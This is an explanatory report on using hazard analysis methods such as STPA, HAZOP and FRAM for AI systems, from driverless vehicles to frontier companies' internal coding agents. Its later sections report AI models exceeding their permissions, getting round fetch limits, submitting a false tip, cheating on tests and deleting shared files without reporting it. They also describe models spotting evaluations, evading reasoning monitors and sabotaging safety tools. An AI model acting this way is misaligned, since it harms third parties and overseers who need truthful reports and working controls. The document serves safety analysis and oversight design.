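At the system level, the team applied the guide word "no" to the camera data. If the images stop briefly, the vehicle may take no action while the current pushes it off course. The proposed measures include acoustic guidance as a second way to find the dock, and keeping a maximum safe distance when the vehicle's software is uncertain. If the images stop permanently, the vehicle may run short of power, so the team proposed a monitor that checks for blank images.

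At the lifecycle level, wrong labels lead to low accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a "latent hazard" because it can't cause an accident until the model's output affects the vehicle. Their measures include checking the labels and setting a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects. They used the word "perturbed" to identify data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the training data, and proposed checking where the data came from.

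The results for the inside of the model are less useful. The team found, for instance, that too few layers could make feature extraction imprecise, and recommended more layers. A machine-learning engineer would already know this, and more layers do not guarantee that the vehicle finds the dock. Engineers rarely specify which features a layer should extract, and without that design intent, "wrong extracting" means little more than that the final answer was wrong. Qi and colleagues suggest that teams may skip this level if measures at the other two are sufficient.

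They also tried to trace causes between levels by matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" at the lifecycle level might explain "no action" at the system level. They conceded that this works only if experts choose the same word for the same problem. As an alternative, they sketched a network of probabilities linking causes, threats and measures, but its numbers were only illustrative.

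The study covers the vehicle's perception but not the learned software that plans its movements. It includes no ordinary HAZOP for comparison and does not count the hazards found only with the new guide words. It shows that HAZOP can extend to labelling and data collection, where people have clear intentions and the work can depart from them.

### The views of aviation specialists

Aviation has some of the strictest safety processes of any industry. European and US rules currently restrict AI to systems that are not safety-critical and prohibit models from learning during a flight. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety or AI about whether these processes would be adequate for wider use of AI. The specialists had worked in aviation for 22 years on average.

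Most thought that some form of certification would still be possible. Regulators could require evidence of how a model performs, as they do for other components, or manufacturers could restrict its outputs to a safe range. One specialist doubted whether it made sense to certify a system designed to keep changing. This objection is weaker for a model that stays fixed until it is recertified, as the current rules require. The pace of change is a more immediate problem, because a manufacturer may spend five years researching and testing a component, while a new version of an AI product may arrive before regulators have seen how the last one performed in service.

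Several specialists worried about emergencies because most flight data come from normal operations. Models can reproduce individual items from their training data, so one specialist's claim that machine learning turns everything into general rules and does not retain special cases is too strong. But a model that has stored an example of a rare emergency may still not recognise the next one. Another specialist pointed out that sensors do not record everything that happens in an emergency.

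The most useful warning for hazard analysts was that some pilots, against instructions, rely on uncertified systems as their main source of information because they find them more attractive than the certified ones. An analysis restricted to officially safety-critical equipment would miss this. An STPA could include it only if the analysts learned which systems pilots actually use.

Hayes and Skogstad compiled 11 risks from the interviews, including unclear responsibility, loss of skills and difficulty investigating accidents. Some were missing from the European regulator's list of AI challenges, and the researchers note that certification tends to overlook those. However, the ten interviewees can't represent the whole industry, and they were giving opinions about future uses. The study did not test any hazard analysis on an aircraft.

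### How far the advantages carry over

Analysts of physical machines can often define operating conditions in numbers. The ferry's instruments can measure wind, and its crew can estimate visibility. A hospital could likewise restrict its summariser to typed records of up to 50 pages in one language. Software could check these limits, but it could not easily tell whether two documents disagree about a drug, which matters more for the patient. As the ferry scenario also shows, limits protect people only if someone or something enforces them.

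Hazards are often easier to measure too. In the quarry that Baumgart and Punnekkat analysed, hazards included a driverless hauler failing to keep a safe distance from people and a hauler entering a dangerous area. Position sensors can detect either within seconds. By contrast, someone has to compare a discharge note with the record to find out whether it matches the treatment, and two claims handlers may disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

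Test data are also easier to produce for vehicles, because engineers understand how cars move and brake and can simulate thousands of approaches to a tunnel exit. The hospital can run old records through its summariser and count the errors, but it can't simulate how carefully a tired doctor will read the results. Offices do have the advantage of time. An insurer can hold every refusal for a day while a second person checks it, but a car has to brake immediately.

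General-purpose models also reverse the order of work in ISO/PAS 8800, in which car makers analyse the vehicle first and derive requirements for the AI from that analysis. The vendor of a language model trains it before most customers have decided how to use it, and a hospital that buys the finished model usually can't inspect the training data. Most of the unsafe control actions in the motorway analysis came before deployment, when the hospital has little control, so it has to test the results and add its own safeguards.

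A narrow deployment can still recover part of the advantage. Analysts can describe the task and collect relevant test cases if the summariser accepts only discharge records and produces only a draft with fixed headings. But if the hospital lets staff chat freely with the same model, a nurse may use it to convert a child's dose, which an analysis of discharge notes will not cover.

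## Analyses of frontier AI companies' own use of their models

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced general-purpose models, also use those models in their own work. Their engineers give tasks to coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct code over many steps. The setting is unusual because an agent may work on the company's systems for training, testing or monitoring AI. Faulty code could therefore weaken the company's checks, whereas a faulty discharge note can harm a patient but does not change the hospital's checks.

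Outside researchers can't observe how frontier AI companies use their own models, so they have analysed this use from public documents. The most important are the companies' safety frameworks, which describe how each company intends to manage severe risks from its models.

### How the companies identify risks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all describe how they identify risks, but none of them names FMEA, HAZOP, STPA or any other hazard analysis method in that description.

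Google DeepMind comes closest to starting from a harm taxonomy. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists "internal risk taxonomies" among its sources, along with staff expertise, outside research and the characteristics of the company's models. The company then identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and sets thresholds for the capabilities a model would need to do so. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff work from threat models, which describe specific ways a model could do damage. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain in it how it chose the threats.

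OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written mainly to show how the company meets new laws, refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks but does not name them. It describes the older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which concentrates on three categories of dangerous capability, as the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

The resulting lists are short. Google DeepMind's has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint entry for automated AI research and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). OpenAI's has the same first three and "loss of control". Short lists make sense for companies looking only for the most severe harms. But these lists start from what a model can do, so an assessor could work through every entry without asking who decides which files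 a coding agent may open.

The companies do consider the setting at later stages. Google DeepMind considers the scale of a deployment and reviews high-risk internal uses once a model reaches certain thresholds. Anthropic expects the danger from misaligned models to arise first inside the major AI companies, because they use the models so extensively. Any of the three companies may also use hazard analysis without disclosing it. They are only part of the industry, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such policies. Still, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the safety practices emerging at frontier companies as often inconsistent with established risk management.

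### Why one team set aside FMEA and HAZOP

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a coding agent at a generic frontier company. They assumed the company had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code, limits on what agents can do, and channels for staff to report concerns. They looked for ways people could still lose control of the changes that AI makes to the company's code and infrastructure.

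The team first considered estimating the risk numerically, by dividing a scenario into steps and giving each a probability. They rejected this because there is no accepted way to divide up such scenarios, no catastrophe of this kind has happened, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply the probabilities.

They set aside FMEA because it lists individual component failures and is less suited to dangers that arise from interactions. They think HAZOP assumes clearly defined nodes with a clear design intent, and does not suit a system in which one part may work against the controls.

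The objection to HAZOP is weaker than it looks. The researchers acknowledge that FRAM, one of the methods they chose instead, also assumes that people and machines are doing their best. Parts of a software company's work have a clear design intent too. A HAZOP team could write "the monitor's warning reaches the reviewer before the code goes live", apply the guide word "late", and arrive at one of the study's main findings. The researchers rejected both older methods on theoretical grounds without trying them, so the study provides no evidence that those methods would have done worse.

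| Method chosen | What the analyst looks for | Size of this analysis |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Missing or inconsistent parts of a plan for controlling a system | 15 controllers, 21 control relationships, about 50 gaps |
| STPA | Control actions that could lead to a hazard | 3 controllers, 7 control actions, 22 unsafe control actions |
| FRAM | Ordinary variations that could combine to cause harm | 6 functions, 4 patterns |

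### Duties with no named owner

STECA, or systems-theoretic early concept analysis, comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by Cody Fleming. Engineers use it when a system exists only as a "concept of operations", a document that describes who will control what. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety duty, and whether the controllers coordinate.

AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on individual models, and Californian and European law. They then made a table of 21 rows, each listing a controller, a control action, the thing it controls and the feedback. They marked an entry "absent" if the public documents did not specify it. They then compared the requirements that followed from the table with other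 evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts. They treated any requirement they could not check as something the company should disclose.

Most of the gaps fell into a few groups. The documents were fairly detailed about day-to-day controls such as monitoring and code review, but less so about who governs them. Four duties had no named owner:

- maintaining the rules on what the model may access
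- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
- pausing or restricting a model that the company no longer trusts
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The documents have a related gap for automated controls. For example, they describe the control that enforces the list of commands an agent may run without asking, but not the person who writes the list. Reviewers look at one change to the list at a time, so they may approve 40 reasonable exceptions in a year without anyone considering what those exceptions allow together.

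The team also found that a named safety officer can expand deployment, by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but that no named person has the authority to restrict it. Their table partly contradicts this, because it gives the same officer authority over scaling decisions, including decisions to restrict deployment. The narrower finding, that the documents name nobody who can pause or restrict a model already in use, is better supported. It is perhaps also more worrying, because an emergency leaves little time to work out who is in charge.

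The gaps also differ between companies. Under Anthropic's current policy, internal experts assess the risks, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The officer approves deployment decisions, which may or may not include withdrawing a model. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined" but leaves key decisions to "the appropriate governance function". OpenAI's framework has a section on allocating responsibility.

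Because Carlucci and colleagues treated three companies as one, better documentation at one company could have hidden a gap at another. They describe their results as findings about the public record. A duty with no publicly named owner may have a good owner inside the company, but an outside auditor can't check whether that person has enough staff or receives the right information.

### Stopping an agent too late

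The STPA used a simpler diagram with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The engineer and the safety team can both stop the agent, and the agent changes the company's code.

The six losses were intellectual property, the integrity of ethical standards and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. The eight hazards were that

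- the agent has more permissions than its task requires
- its output goes into use without an effective independent check
- people see critical monitoring data only after automated filtering
- safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy
- the agent has a task beyond those the company has validated it for
- the agent works faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene
- the model influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it
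- the company cannot safely undo the agent's work or shut it down.

Carlucci and colleagues list only the company's losses. They explain that society is a separate stakeholder at a higher level, and that including its losses would blur the system boundary. STPA does not require this choice, since Leveson and Thomas count deaths in the city near their example nuclear power station as losses. A company that lists only its own losses could rank a danger to the public below a danger to its revenue.

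The unsafe control action that the analysts discuss most is the safety team stopping the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. They suggest that the warning may arrive late, or that the safety team may recognise the problem at once but have to wait for approval.

A company would need to know whether the delay in warning a person or the delay in approving a stop matters more. In one hypothetical case, an agent changes the code every five minutes, a warning takes 30 minutes to reach a person, and approval to stop the agent takes another two hours. The 30 minutes is roughly the monitoring delay in the public documents, and the other figures are invented. The agent makes 6 changes before the warning arrives and 24 more before the stop is approved. Halving the first delay would prevent 3 changes, and halving the second would prevent 12. In this case, letting the engineer on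 duty stop the agent without asking would achieve more than a better monitor, which is the obvious thing for an AI company to buy.

The team derived constraints for before, during and after each hazard. For the hazard of safeguards not matching the model's abilities, the company must keep the safeguards at least equal to those abilities. If the model outgrows the safeguards, the company must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. If losses have already occurred, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, and validate the safeguards before using the model again.

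Yet the diagram has no control action for approving a new model or adjusting the safeguards, the two decisions most likely to create or prevent this mismatch. It also omits the executives and policy owners who might make these decisions. An analyst who added the STECA controllers to the STPA diagram could have examined what happens if someone approves a new model before the safety team has adjusted its monitoring.

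The loss scenarios also became less specific. The team produced about 250 with help from a language model, found them too detailed to characterise, and reduced them to about 30 general types, such as "diffusion of responsibility" and excessive trust in automation. A safety team could use these types as a checklist, but they leave out specifics, such as which two people each thought the other was watching.

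### Checks that weaken together

Erik Hollnagel's FRAM is useful for systems that can go wrong even when every control works as intended. The analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its timing. Two functions are coupled if the output of one affects the other. The analyst then considers what would happen if several functions performed at the poorer end of their normal range at once.

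Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. Four were everyday activities: a developer gives the agent work, the agent writes code, reviewers accept or reject it, and monitors watch the agent. The other two, providing computers and setting policies, were conditions they assumed would stay stable during a single task. The team identified four patterns.

**Correlated drift.** The same policies affect all four activities, and the same pressures affect those policies. Managers want faster work and staff get tired of false alarms, so permissions widen, alerts become less sensitive and reviews become less thorough, each for a sensible reason. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, together they miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each check's miss rate doubles to 20%, together they miss 0.8%, which is eight times as many harmful changes.

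When the company installs a new model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. The hospital in the constructed example faces the same problem when its vendor replaces the summariser. The companies' frameworks address part of this problem. Google DeepMind checks whether a later version has meaningful new abilities before releasing it outside the company, and Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither step by itself retunes the monitors that watch the company's own agents.

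**Saturation of the codebase**

The agent reads existing code before it writes more. Over time, more and more of the code, tests and documentation is its own work, and people start to treat that work as normal. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the mistake may end up in the tests that should detect it.

**Review that follows the explanation.** The reviewer receives the agent's explanation with the code, and may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could make this mistake. The company could try having reviewers read the code first, which would take little effort.

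FRAM normally assumes that technology is predictable and that people cause most of the variation. The team had to drop this assumption because an AI agent's work can vary as much as a person's, and much faster. They also discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control.

### What public documents cannot settle

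Carlucci and colleagues had expected a lack of public information to be a serious obstacle. They found enough to build a plausible model of a company, but not enough to confirm that any of the hazards occurs. This limits FRAM most, because it requires analysts to observe how people actually work, and published policies describe how they are supposed to work.

The team kept all three models simple and warned that other analysts could reasonably have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. They also declined to rank their findings because they had no data on how often the hazards occur. A company with incident records could rank them itself.

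They conclude that all three methods produced findings that an analysis of the model alone would have missed. This is plausible for the missing owners, which no test of a model could reveal. But they did not assess the model alone for comparison, and they did not try a harm taxonomy, whose usual entry for overreliance might have identified some of the same problems. They also did not test the recommended order of STECA, then STPA, then FRAM, because they worked on all three in parallel.

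Companies could test several of the findings with figures they probably already have or could collect:

- how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover
- how long it takes from an alert to an intervention
- how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle
- how many exceptions to the permission rules exist, and how old they are.

If the number of exceptions doubled in a year while the amount of code per reviewer tripled, drift would be a serious concern. Some of these figures could expose weaknesses, so Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

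### Prompts for each part of the control loop

An analyst who uses STPA on AI still has to think of the causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for this step, much as HAZOP provides guide words. It lists ways the characteristics of AI could disrupt each part of a simple control loop in which a person oversees a system that contains AI.

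The table gives one of their prompts for each part of the loop, with constructed questions for two settings.

| Part of the loop | Prompt | Coding agent | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control algorithm (how the person decides what to do) | The person depends on the AI too much to restrict it | Would managers halt the agent a week before a product launch? | Would the hospital switch off the summariser if doctors no longer had time to write the notes? |
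| Process model (what the person believes about the system) | The person overestimates the AI's abilities | Do engineers give the agent harder tasks than anyone has tested it on? | Do doctors assume that the summariser reads scanned charts? |
| Controlled process (the system that contains the AI) | The AI ranks its goals differently from what its designers intended | Does the agent favour finishing quickly over testing its code? | Does the summariser favour a short note over a complete one? |
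| Actuator and sensor (the routes for commands and feedback) | A command or feedback arrives late or not at all | How long does an order to stop take to reach the agent? | Does a family doctor's correction ever reach the ward? |

Other prompts concern safety rules that are missing, out of date or too slow to apply. One covers rules that an organisation relaxes after a period without accidents, although it may only have been lucky. This prompt could help a hospital decide when to end the pharmacists' second check of discharge notes.

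A safety analyst can use the table of prompts to look for causes of a hazard, while a regulator can start from a characteristic of AI, such as its speed, and see which hazards it might contribute to. The table resembles a taxonomy of causes, but the analyst consults it only after drawing a diagram of the system that shows its setting.

Barrett and colleagues restricted the framework to systems already in operation, with a human controller. It does not cover

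- the design and development of the AI
- higher levels of management and regulation
- AI that acts as a controller or assists one
- several AI agents interacting, or separate AI systems affecting one another
- people who deliberately undermine control
- systems that improve themselves, or that have no single controller.

They also do not address how to align a model with human intentions or whether companies should build more capable models, and they leave open whether the framework could apply to AI far more capable than people.

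These exclusions are substantial for a frontier company. Five of the 15 controllers in the STECA study are AI systems that monitor agents, filter warnings or review code. The prompts would help with how an engineer supervises an agent, but not with how an AI reviewer supervises the same agent. The framework is much better suited to a hospital that uses one summariser and has a doctor sign each note.

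The researchers tried the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI to find bomb threats in private chats. They found the framework straightforward to apply and many of its prompts relevant, though they had written the prompts themselves. They did not compare it with other methods, and they state that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every hazard. They cite Mylius (2025), who applied STPA to a coding agent and found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analyses may miss. This study and the analysis of the generic company are not fully independent, since Fillingham is an author of both.

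The chat-monitoring case has one loss (a bomb exploding in a crowded area) and one hazard (a threat that nobody identifies). The researchers mention false alarms only as something to keep within design limits. An innocent person whom the AI flags could face a police raid, and everyone in the monitored chats loses some privacy, but the analysis counts neither as a loss. The prompts could not correct this omission, because they help analysts find causes for losses the analysts have already chosen.

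## What the analyses miss when a model behaves in unforeseen ways

In the analyses of hospitals, vehicles and AI companies, most hazards came from people, procedures and ordinary software. A trained model is another source of hazards because it can learn behavior that no design document specifies.

Suppose the summariser in the constructed example has learned to tone down alarming passages because its raters preferred reassuring ones. The hospital's record reads "major haemorrhage, four units of blood transfused" and the discharge note reads "some bleeding, which settled with treatment". Nothing in the note is false, but a family doctor who reads it may restart the blood thinner too soon.

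### One habit, four methods

An FMEA team starts from functions, so it records the habit only if the habit stops a function from working. The hospital's team wrote that the model must list every current drug with its dose, and the softened note does so. If the team had also written "the note conveys how serious each event was", it could have recorded "understates a bleed" as a failure mode, but it would still have needed a cause. The hospital can't see what the vendor's raters preferred, so the team would probably have written "model error", which nobody at the hospital can fix. The vendor might not have recorded a failure at all, since its raters rewarded the softer wording.

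HAZOP needs a design intent. If the intent is "the note presents each complication as being as severe as the record shows", the guide word "less" prompts the team to consider a note that understates a bleed. But few teams would think to specify tone. This is harder with an agent that chooses its own steps, because the team can't list the nodes in advance or write an intent for each.

STPA gets further because the analysts can write "the summariser provides a draft that describes a major bleed as minor when the family doctor has to decide about a blood thinner [H-1]" without knowing anything about the training. They have more difficulty explaining why this would happen, which is the next step. They would probably suppose that the software did not collect the transfusion record, or that the model misread it. The hospital would then improve the supply of documents, but the notes would still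 understate major bleeds because the model already had the right information.

FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption, though none of the patterns they found requires such an agent. Training can also weaken a safeguard even if the model has no intent to evade it. For example, if the vendor retrained the summariser on whether doctors accept its drafts, training would favour drafts whose mistakes doctors do not notice.

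In the invented figures below, doctors catch 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones.

| Per 10,000 notes | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors that doctors miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 160 | 40 | 8 + 32 = 40 |
| After retraining | 20 | 60 | 1 + 48 = 49 |

The total number of errors falls by 60%, from 200 to 80, but the number of missed errors rises to 49. An analyst who treated the errors as ordinary variation would expect missed errors to fall by 60% too, to 16.

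### Why learned behaviour escapes the system boundary

In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues excluded the model's internals from their system boundaries, partly because developers do not control what the model learns and sometimes do not understand it. Analysts who do the same examine the decisions around the model, such as the choice of training data, but may never consider what the model learned from those data. Rismani and colleagues suggest recording a change in what the model has learned as a change in a controller's process model, which is sensible but requires someone to notice the change first.

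Barrett and colleagues point out that people, like AI models, can be inscrutable and deceptive, and that analysts have applied STPA to large organisations full of them. The comparison is fair for unsafe control actions, which analysts can list without knowing the controller's motives. It is less convincing for causes, because analysts know from their own lives that tired doctors skip checks and that staff hide mistakes from a harsh manager, but they have much less experience of what a model may learn. Barrett and colleagues also note that AI may differ from people in its speed, in how strongly it optimises and in how widely it could deceive. However, their prompts for control loops include a model that obeys an order to stop only when the order suits its own goals, so an analyst who used them would at least consider that cause.

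### Unintended actions on real websites

We can check this reasoning against incidents and experiments. In each case, though, we are inferring what an earlier hazard analysis would have contained, not reporting a published finding, and hindsight makes it easy to give a method too much credit.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its Claude models:

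- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

In the form case, the model's task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model sent false information to a public body on 18 July. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything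 Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

A HAZOP team could have taken "the agent performs harmless practice tasks" as the intent, applied the guide word "as well as", and arrived at a task with real effects. STPA analysts would probably have listed "the agent submits a form when someone outside the test may act on it" as an unsafe control action. They might also have noticed that the evaluators had no timely feedback about what the agent was sending. An FMEA team would have needed a separate row for submitting forms, which it might not have had if it treated "perform the task" as a single step.

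Most analysts would have suggested unclear instructions as the cause. That partly explains the form, since the instructions had a gap, but it doesn't explain why the model invented the information. It doesn't explain the shortened links at all, because there the model went around an existing limit. A team that expected the limit either to work or to fail would have tested whether it blocked the addresses it was supposed to block, and the limit might have passed that test.

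A harm taxonomy would have helped less here. OpenAI's "loss of control" category and Google DeepMind's misalignment entry are broad enough to cover all four kinds of action, but neither would have led anyone to add forms to the list of forbidden acts.

### A cause that was real but incomplete

More serious incidents show that an analyst can find a real cause and still miss part of the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

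An STPA would suit this case well, because the model is a controller whose process model is false as a result of false information people gave it. An FMEA could also have listed the misconfiguration, since it is a single failure. Either way, the obvious remedy is to isolate the test properly and describe it truthfully to the model.

But correcting the false belief would not have been enough. Anthropic reports that when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people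 and organisations.

Some of Anthropic's other findings about the first four incidents are reassuring, although the company was assessing its own products. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to end the task, and never tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model for a cyberattack.

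### Cheating on ordinary tasks

AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model cheats by satisfying the check on its work without doing the work properly. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents do this. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and counts as cheating any tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this.

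STPA, HAZOP or FMEA could have produced the entry "the agent deletes a file that someone needs". The analysts would probably have assumed that the agent lacked information about who was using the file, and recommended providing it. But if the agent already had that information and deleted the file because this was the quickest way to reach its target, the recommendation would not prevent the deletion.

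A taxonomy could do better here, especially one compiled from incidents, because the team needs to know that agents sometimes cheat. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 public complaints about AI agents into categories such as overeagerness (43%), destructive actions (17%) and unauthorised access (7%). A hospital that read these categories before its STPA would have several new causes to consider. But 43% of the complaints are also labelled "other misalignment", so even a list made for this behaviour has no precise name for much of it. The complaints are also unverified, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small shortcut, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often each behaviour occurs.

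An FMEA team that used Gray Swan's rates as occurrence scores would face two problems. Even the lowest rate, 0.8% (one run in 125), is 16 times the one-in-2,000 rate that scores a 4 on the older AIAG scale. More importantly, the rates may not hold in another setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of one another's submissions.

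| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with a promise to accept work that passed the visible tests | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |

Cheating also carried over to new work. When given a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

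Copying a cheat is an unforeseen model behaviour, but the cheat's spread through a network is an emergent property of the system, so an analysis of a single agent would not reveal it. The FRAM study by Carlucci and colleagues came close to identifying this spread when it described agents treating earlier agents' code as normal. An STPA analyst might have found it by tracing what happens after a correct action. The reviewer rejects the cheat, but the rejected work stays in the record, where other agents can read it. To follow this up, the analyst would have needed some reason to believe that reading a cheat is dangerous.

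The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses a common worry about such results. A high rate of cheating is a good reason for caution, but a low rate is a weaker reason for confidence, because Vaid's agents seldom cheated when working alone and mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it.

### Models that recognise tests

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This matters for an STPA because the people who control a model depend on feedback about it. In the constructed hospital, for example, management approves new versions of the summariser based on the vendor's test results.

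Suppose the summariser sometimes skips the last pages of a long record to finish quickly, but never when it detects a test.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with skipped pages in real use | 5% | 8% |
| Tests that the model recognises | 80% | 95% |
| Notes with skipped pages in tests | 0.2 × 5% = 1% | 0.05 × 8% = 0.4% |

Management sees the rate in tests fall from 1% to 0.4% and approves the new version, although the rate on the wards has risen from 5% to 8%. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because averaging reduces random error, but these results are all wrong in the same direction.

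STPA analysts look for wrong feedback, so their scenarios could well include "the test results do not reflect real use". They would probably attribute this to unrepresentative test records and ask the vendor for a wider selection. A taxonomy with an entry for deception might suggest the right cause, but would not show which of the hospital's decisions depend on the tests. An analyst who used both could find the problem and its consequence.

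Other kinds of feedback may be weak for a similar reason. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. A control diagram would show test results, the agent's own account and a monitor of its reasoning as three separate arrows. An analyst might count these as three independent checks, but they all depend on what the model produces. The hospital would learn more if pharmacists compared a random sample of real discharge notes with the original records, since the model could not predict which notes they would pick.

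### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did.

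In this case, an earlier analysis would have missed both the effect and its cause. An FMEA of the training data could easily have included "the examples contain insecure code", with vulnerable software as the effect, but few teams would have added "the model gives dangerous advice about other subjects". The methods help analysts trace a fault to its consequences, but somebody has to know that the two are connected, and nobody knew this before such experiments.

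A closer inspection of the code would not have been enough either. When Betley and colleagues repeated the training with the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users said they wanted it for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have found the same flaws in both sets.

Anthropic found something similar in more realistic conditions. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an experimental model that learned to cheat in the real coding environments the company trained it on. The model then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this.

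A taxonomy written before 2025 would not have contained this risk either, though one written now could. This is an advantage of taxonomies, because once a single experiment has found a risk, every later team can learn of it from the list, though only in imprecise terms. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its summariser on old files in which handlers overstated the evidence to justify refusals. The analysts could predict that the summaries would overstate evidence too, but not whether the model would also become less honest in its other work, which they would have to test.

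### Using evaluation results in the analysis

Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies combine model evaluations with hazard analysis of the surrounding system. In an STPA, evaluation results can correct the process models of the people in charge. For instance, a manager who relies on an agent to report its own mistakes should stop after reading about the British tests and look for another source of feedback.

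Results can also suggest loss scenarios. In a set of case studies, researchers at Anthropic argue that concrete examples, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. An analyst could look for where each example might happen in the control diagram.

This repair takes little work, but it covers only behaviour that someone has already seen. Evaluation results also come from tests that a model may distinguish from real use, in settings unlike the customer's. They are therefore more useful for deciding which causes to include than for estimating how often those causes occur.

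### Constraints that hold whatever the cause

A constraint can prevent an unsafe action even if nobody knows why a model would take it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious. When it detects unexpected internet access or an attempt to escape from a test environment, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It does so whether the model is confused, reckless or following a bad instruction.

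The hospital could address the softened notes more simply by having the software copy the transfusion record and laboratory results into every note unchanged. The family doctor would then see that the bleed was serious, and nobody would have to find out what the raters had preferred.

Such constraints depend on their wording. "Nothing destructive" did not stop the model from submitting a form, and the limits on fetching web pages did not stop it from using shortened links. It is usually safer to list what an agent may do than what it may not, because an agent that can only read pages cannot submit a form. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Restrictions like these make the agent less useful, and evaluators learn less about how it behaves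 on real websites.

### Watching the assumptions

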